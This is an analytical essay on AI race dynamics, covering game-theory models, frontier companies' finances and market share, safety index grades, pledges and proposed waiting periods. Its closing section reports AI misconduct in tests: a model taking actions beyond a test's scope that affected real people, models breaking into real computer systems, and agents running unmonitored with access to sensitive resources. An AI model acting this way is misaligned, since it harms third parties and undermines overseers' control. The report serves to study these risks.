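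There is a little experimental evidence on how people behave in such races. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 people played in pairs. In each round, a player chose Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and earned them more right away but increased their risk of a setback if they won or tied. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step that a player was ahead reduced their odds of choosing Unsafe next by about a quarter. This reduction disappeared if the leading player had just chosen Unsafe.

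This supports the idea that a lead encourages caution, but mainly in people who were already being careful. The evidence is weak because the researchers had not planned this analysis in advance and the effect of a lead was statistically significant in only one of their two main versions. The setback also hurt only the player who took the risk, while an AI disaster would hurt everyone.

### Customers, liability and managers

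Most of these models assume that safety work only slows a developer down, but customers may avoid an unreliable AI system, so some safety work also helps a company compete. Suppose this halves how much safety work slows a developer in Armstrong and colleagues' model, making the score c − s/2. A developer with a lead of 0.2 at an enmity of 0.8 then chooses a safety level of 0.5 instead of 0.25. But customers reward only the safety they can see. English hospitals in the 1990s competed on waiting times while more of their heart attack patients died, and an AI company could similarly make its products more reliable while neglecting rarer and much worse dangers.

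Liability could change the incentives more directly. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that a catastrophe shared by both sides doesn't affect the decision to deploy first, however large it is. A legal penalty that falls only on the company responsible would affect that decision. But no company could pay for a global catastrophe, so the threat of a penalty works better for smaller disasters that courts and companies would survive.

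Even well-designed liability does not remove the pressure from rivals. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) modeled two firms that can release an AI system now or test it first. They found that a single firm's incentives match society's when the ratio of the harm it doesn't pay for to the harm it pays for equals the ratio of consumers' benefit to its profit. For example, if consumers gain three times as much as the firm, it should pay for a quarter of the harm. With two firms, the advantage of being first can still lead both to release too early. But if their technologies are similar and testing reveals little, each may instead wait for the other to try its system on the public.

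The models also assume that developers pursue their goals efficiently. Managers with a secure lead may have slack and become careless about safety without developing AI any faster. Competition seems to have reduced this kind of slack in English hospitals after 2006. But managers who prefer a quiet life might not use every advantage, and might accept a pause that a more ambitious rival would refuse.

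Leaders' beliefs about risk may matter more than rivals or resources. A lead lets a company be more careful, but its managers won't use it that way if they think the danger is imaginary. In Polborn's model, a player that doubts the danger acts much like one that cares more about winning, and a single such player can set the level of risk for everyone. With α = 3 and two players whose π is 0.1, the risk of catastrophe is about 7 percent. If one player's π rises to 0.5 and the other's stays at 0.1, the risk rises to 23 percent. Polborn's finding that extra rivals reduce risk therefore holds only if the newcomers are no more reckless than the existing players. If a third player with a π of 0.5 joins the original two, the risk rises from 7 percent to 22 percent.

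## Finances, market position and safety practice at frontier AI companies

Several AI companies have plenty of money, but none appears to have a secure lead over its rivals that it could use for safety.

### How long leads last

OpenAI looked dominant at the end of 2023. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, report that it had 39 percent of the market for generative AI and that Microsoft, which built its products on OpenAI's models, had another 30 percent. Counting the two as one seller gives a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of at least 69² = 4,761, close to the 5,000 of a market split equally between two firms. But by November 2024, 16 labs had models that beat the original GPT-4. Elon Musk's xAI had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding.

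Turnover has stayed fast since then. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets*, a 2026 policy brief, tracks which models offer the best performance at each price. The number of developers with such a model rose from two to eight in three years, and models keep that position for only a few months. The count includes cheap, less capable models, so a developer can be counted without threatening the company with the most capable model. Quality-adjusted prices fell by nearly 80 percent between January 2024 and April 2026.

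Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, provide a more direct test of how long a lead lasts. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) identifies when a publicly available closed model first matched the scores of the best open-weight models on a common index. On December 3, 2026, the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

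Open models are probably more than three months behind closed ones. The research group Epoch AI puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, found a gap of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private ones, perhaps because developers tune their models to the public ones. Raschka adds that closed labs may have reached the same scores earlier with models they had not released. Even ten months is far less time than a new rival to Boeing would need to catch up.

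Customers can also switch to cheaper models. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that Moonshot charges half as much for Kimi K3.1 Pro as Anthropic does for Claude Opus 5.5, and that the two models performed about equally in Moonshot's own tests.

### Why the market could still concentrate

Korinek and Vipra expect strong pressure toward concentration, mainly because of rising costs. Spending on computing power for frontier models had grown about threefold a year. If AI sales bring the industry G a year after running costs, and each company must spend F a year to stay at the frontier, at most G/F companies can break even. If G is $60 billion and F is $10 billion, six companies can break even. If G then doubles in a year while F triples, only four can, and after another such year only two. But the market could also grow faster than costs, which would raise the number.

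Unlike social media users, ChatGPT users gain little when others join, so they have no strong reason to gather on one service, although many stay where they are out of habit. A lab that uses its best models to build the next ones could still turn a short lead into a lasting one.

For now, chip and cloud computing companies hold the more secure market positions. Nvidia had 90 percent of the market for graphics chips in 2023, and three companies had 74 percent of the cloud market, according to the OECD. The five largest US technology firms spent $400 billion on capital investment in 2025 and are forecast to spend $660 billion in 2026. Much of the industry's spare cash is evidently going into growth.

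A company that expects the market to concentrate also has a reason to hurry. Korinek and Vipra compare AI with earlier digital markets, where many firms accepted years of losses in the hope of becoming one of the few survivors. If today's leading AI companies expect the same, the prospect of a secure position could make them less careful now.

### Do richer companies score better?

The most detailed outside comparison of safety practices is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute, an advocacy group that works to reduce extreme risks from AI, organized a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. For the index's July edition, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to June 3. Most of the experts work on AI risk, and the grades reflect their judgment of what a responsible company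 should do.

Financial information is much patchier. Anthropic had two profitable quarters in a row, according to the *Financial Times*, as cited in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026). OpenAI and xAI lost a lot of money in 2025. Musk's rocket company SpaceX bought xAI in early 2026, and the business is now called SpaceXAI. Google and Meta can pay for AI from their advertising profits.

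| Company | Finances | Market position | Framework grade | Overall grade and score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Parent earns over $100 billion a year | Near the frontier; parent also makes chips and sells cloud services | C | C (2.01) |
| Meta | Earns about $60 billion a year | Near the frontier, after years behind | C- | D+ (1.32) |
| Anthropic | Recently profitable | Best public model in Raschka's comparison | B- | C+ (2.66) |
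| OpenAI | Lost billions of dollars in 2025 | Near the frontier; clear leader in 2023 | C+ | C (2.28) |
| SpaceXAI | Lost over $1 billion in one quarter of 2025, as xAI | In the top three in late 2024 | D | F (0.65) |
| Alibaba Cloud | Parent earned over $17 billion in the year to March 2025 | Large Chinese developer | D- | D- (0.87) |
| Moonshot | Private; investors include Alibaba and Tencent | Best open-weight model | Not graded | Not graded |

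The framework grade rates a company's safety framework, its published rules on which safeguards a model needs at each level of capability. The table omits safety spending because companies do not report it in a comparable form. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in September 2026 that the company had always devoted a "substantial fraction" of its efforts to AI risks, but gave no percentage (*We Must Pace the Frontier*). Even a percentage would be hard to interpret, because work that stops a model from making mistakes also makes the model easier to sell.

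Wealth explains little of the pattern in the scores. Google, Meta and Alibaba have the most profitable parent businesses, and they average 1.40, compared with 1.21 for the other six companies in the index. Picking three of the nine companies at random would produce a gap at least this large 36 percent of the time (30 of the 84 possible picks). If SpaceXAI also counts as rich because of its parent, the rich companies score lower on average, at 1.21 compared with 1.32 for the others.

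With so few companies, only an extreme pattern would be distinguishable from chance. Four of the 84 possible groups would pass the usual 5 percent test, and all four include Anthropic. Rose had data on 35 airlines over 30 years and still struggled to measure the effect of profits on safety.

The companies also differ in many ways besides their finances. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic because they disagreed with OpenAI's increasingly commercial direction, so its interest in safety predates its profits. Chinese companies work under different laws, and the three in the index all scored below 0.9. Of the index's 37 indicators, 10 concern information sharing, so a careful but secretive company would score badly.

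The scores match market position better than wealth, because the three companies with the highest grades have all been at or near the frontier for years. Perhaps being ahead lets companies be more cautious. But leaders also attract more attention from governments and outside testers, and they may employ more of the researchers who care about safety, either of which could also explain their grades.

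Comparing each company's grades over time removes some of these differences. Between December 2025 and July 2026, xAI fell from D to F even though it had gained a richer parent company. Meta rose from D to D+, OpenAI fell from C+ to C, and Anthropic stayed at C+ around the time it became profitable. These changes do not suggest that money quickly improves safety practice, but half a year is a short time and the panel's standards may have changed.

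The opportunity cost of safety explains most of the faults the panel found better than a shortage of cash does. The Future of Life Institute says that OpenAI's leaders can overrule its internal safety group, that it is unclear who at Google DeepMind could stop a release against the executives' wishes, and that there is no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI. Giving a safety group a binding veto costs almost nothing until the group uses it, which could delay a valuable launch.

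Law seems to have had some effect on safety practice. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published fuller safety frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached, and rich and poor companies did so at about the same time. Strict FAA inspections may similarly have kept large airlines careful in financially bad years as well as good ones.

### OpenAI's computing pledge

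In July 2023, when OpenAI had a clear lead, it made an unusually specific promise about safety. It set up a team to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people, and committed to giving the team 20 percent of the computing power the company had secured by then, over four years.

Ten months later the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Citing people familiar with the team, *Fortune* reported that month that it had never received anything close to 20 percent and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests.

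The promise was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered only a share of the computing power OpenAI had in 2023. Korinek and Vipra report that the computing power used to train frontier models had grown by a factor of about 4.1 a year. If OpenAI's total grew that fast, the promised amount would equal about 5 percent of it after one year and about 1 percent after two.

Although OpenAI was ahead of its competitors, it was not generous with computing power for its safety team. Chips the team used could not be used to train the next model or serve paying customers, and demand was growing quickly. OpenAI was also losing money and depended on investors, so the episode does not show what a leader with large profits would have done. Google has large profits, but its researchers also compete with its products for chips.

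### Safety rules that depend on rivals

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models came close to certain dangers, according to the Future of Life Institute. Some now make their commitments depend on what competitors do.

OpenAI added such a clause to its framework in April 2025. The clause allows OpenAI to relax its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the danger of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework stated more generally that the company's adoption of some measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

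In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to stop training models if it could not make them safe enough. *Time* reported that the new policy commits the company to delaying development if its leaders believe both that Anthropic is leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. This is close to a formal version of the idea that a secure lead makes a developer more cautious. If leads last only a few months, however, Anthropic's leaders may seldom feel far enough ahead to apply the policy.

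The argument for such clauses is that a careful company does the world little good by stopping alone. If a reckless rival takes its customers and its place at the frontier, the danger remains and the careful company has less influence over it. This argument is convincing when the rival's model can already do the same harm, but less so when the careful company's model would be the most dangerous one available, because releasing it would create a new risk.

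These clauses also let the least careful company lower everyone's standards, as a single reckless player does in Polborn's race model. OpenAI's conditions limit this, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them. An outside body could make that decision more credibly, since it would have no product to launch.

### Moonshot's weaker hacking model

Moonshot gave up some of Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability to make it less dangerous, despite intense competition. It removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training data, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent, as The Next Web reported in October 2026 in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. The company had a good reason to act during training, because once people can download a model, its developer can no longer monitor them or block their requests.

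Moonshot gave up a fairly small share of the possible improvement. The previous model, Kimi K3, had scored 33 percent, so the loss was 9.5 points of a possible 57.5-point gain, or about a sixth. The restriction may have made K3.1 Pro less dangerous than an unrestricted version, but the release still gave the public a far more capable hacking tool than K3.

Moonshot lost little commercially either. Franzen (2026) reports in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that the model overtook OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a widely used index. The title of a Chinese commentary by 字母榜 (2026), *K3.1 Pro让了一只手，仍吊打GPT-6 Astra*, even treats the restriction as a boast, meaning that K3.1 Pro gave its opponent a head start and still thrashed it. Most customers want help with programming or financial analysis and have no use for an attack tool. Competition discourages this kind of precaution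 much less than one that delays a release or makes the whole model worse.

The case also counts against the idea that only rich or secure companies take precautions. But one decision is not enough to judge how careful Moonshot is in general, and the company may also have wanted to avoid trouble with regulators. A better test would be whether it took a precaution that meant losing the lead among open-weight models.

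### Amodei's proposed waiting periods

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed laws that would slow down all the leading companies together, though he does not support a general pause. The laws would include mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the labs and government power to block risky training. A company would also have to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, so that people have time to find faults in the model before it influences its successors.

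Anthropic has adopted a milder version on its own. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next, and it has delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. Lotz's *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026) reports the delay as its main news.

The length of Anthropic's lead helps explain the difference between 14 days and 60 to 90. If each day of waiting cost a full day of progress, these delays would use up the following shares of its 93-day lead over Kimi K3.1 Pro:

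| Delay | Days | Share of a 93-day lead |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own waiting period | 14 | 15% |
| Anthropic's training delay | 42 | 45% |
| Proposed legal minimum, low end | 60 | 65% |
| Proposed legal minimum, high end | 90 | 97% |

The real cost is lower, because Anthropic's researchers can keep working with older models while they wait. But Anthropic's closed-model rivals may be closer to it than Moonshot is, and it would have to wait again with each much stronger model. A company in this position has good reason to want a law that also slows its competitors.

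Investors did not seem alarmed. Anthropic's recently listed shares rose about 8 percent in early trading after the announcement, Parekh writes, citing Reuters. One morning's trading is weak evidence, and investors may have liked the prospect of a law more than the delay itself. Share prices can also rise despite serious safety problems, as Boeing's did between its two crashes.

Axios reported in December in *AI leaders beg* that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the industry they are supposed to control, often by keeping out new competitors. Amodei's company, Anthropic, would have a motive to seek such rules. Karpf had already pointed out in September, after Amodei's first essay, that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow down.

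Whether the objection holds depends on the part of the plan. A compulsory audit costing $10 million would be trivial for Anthropic but a serious burden for a start-up, so such rules should apply only to large developers. The waiting period would mainly slow companies that already have very strong models, including the leader. American law would not bind Moonshot in China, which could use the time to catch up. But a US rival that made a sudden breakthrough would also have to wait before building on it, which would help protect the leader. Amodei's plan could therefore benefit Anthropic and still be good policy.

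Anthropic's own pace has not slowed so far. In early November, before the company announced its delay, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing AI twice as fast as a year earlier. A short wait between models may do little if each model speeds up the work that follows.

### Good practice and actual safety

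Anthropic has the best overall grade in the index, but that does not establish that its models are safe. The company stated that, as of July 2026, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, meaning models that pursue aims their developers did not intend. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and reviews companies' claims about them, tentatively agreed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or training.

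This matters because companies are racing to increase capability. Similarly, a small airline's clean record would not show that it could safely fly ten times as much. METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher level of risk. METR also saw examples, missing from the public version, that made Anthropic's monitoring look weaker than outsiders would have thought.

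METR's review was brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and METR did not change its conclusions.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also contains evidence that safety work can fail in ordinary ways. The company raised its rating of the misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), it had also failed for eleven months to notice a gap in the software that screens for requests about chemical and biological weapons. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists other problems the company disclosed, including an accidental use of misaligned behavior in training and AI agents that ran unmonitored with access to sensitive resources. More money might have paid for more checks, but parts of the screening and monitoring Anthropic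 already had did not work.

In tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 took actions beyond the scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs, and these actions affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The testers had deliberately given the model internet access, and Anthropic's usual protections against hacking were off, so the result shows that the model could behave badly but not how often it does so in normal use.

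In four other cases, Claude models broke into real computer systems during tests because a setup error had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company found these cases. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 records and found three of the cases, but missed a set of records that contained the fourth. It then scanned about 481 million records and found no others as serious.

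A company that had never looked for such incidents would have reported none. Rose had the same problem with airlines' incident reports. Incident counts at Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot would therefore reflect how the companies search and report more than how safe they are. Useful comparisons would require the same outside tests for every company and rules on what companies must report.

Competition also limits what outsiders can learn. METR later studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought the company's models might already have crossed its threshold for an early warning. Readers cannot fully check the reasoning, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to METR's *Independent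 Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic said it made the redactions to withhold information that could speed up other developers. A company with no close rivals would have less need for such secrecy, though it might also have less need to win anyone's trust.
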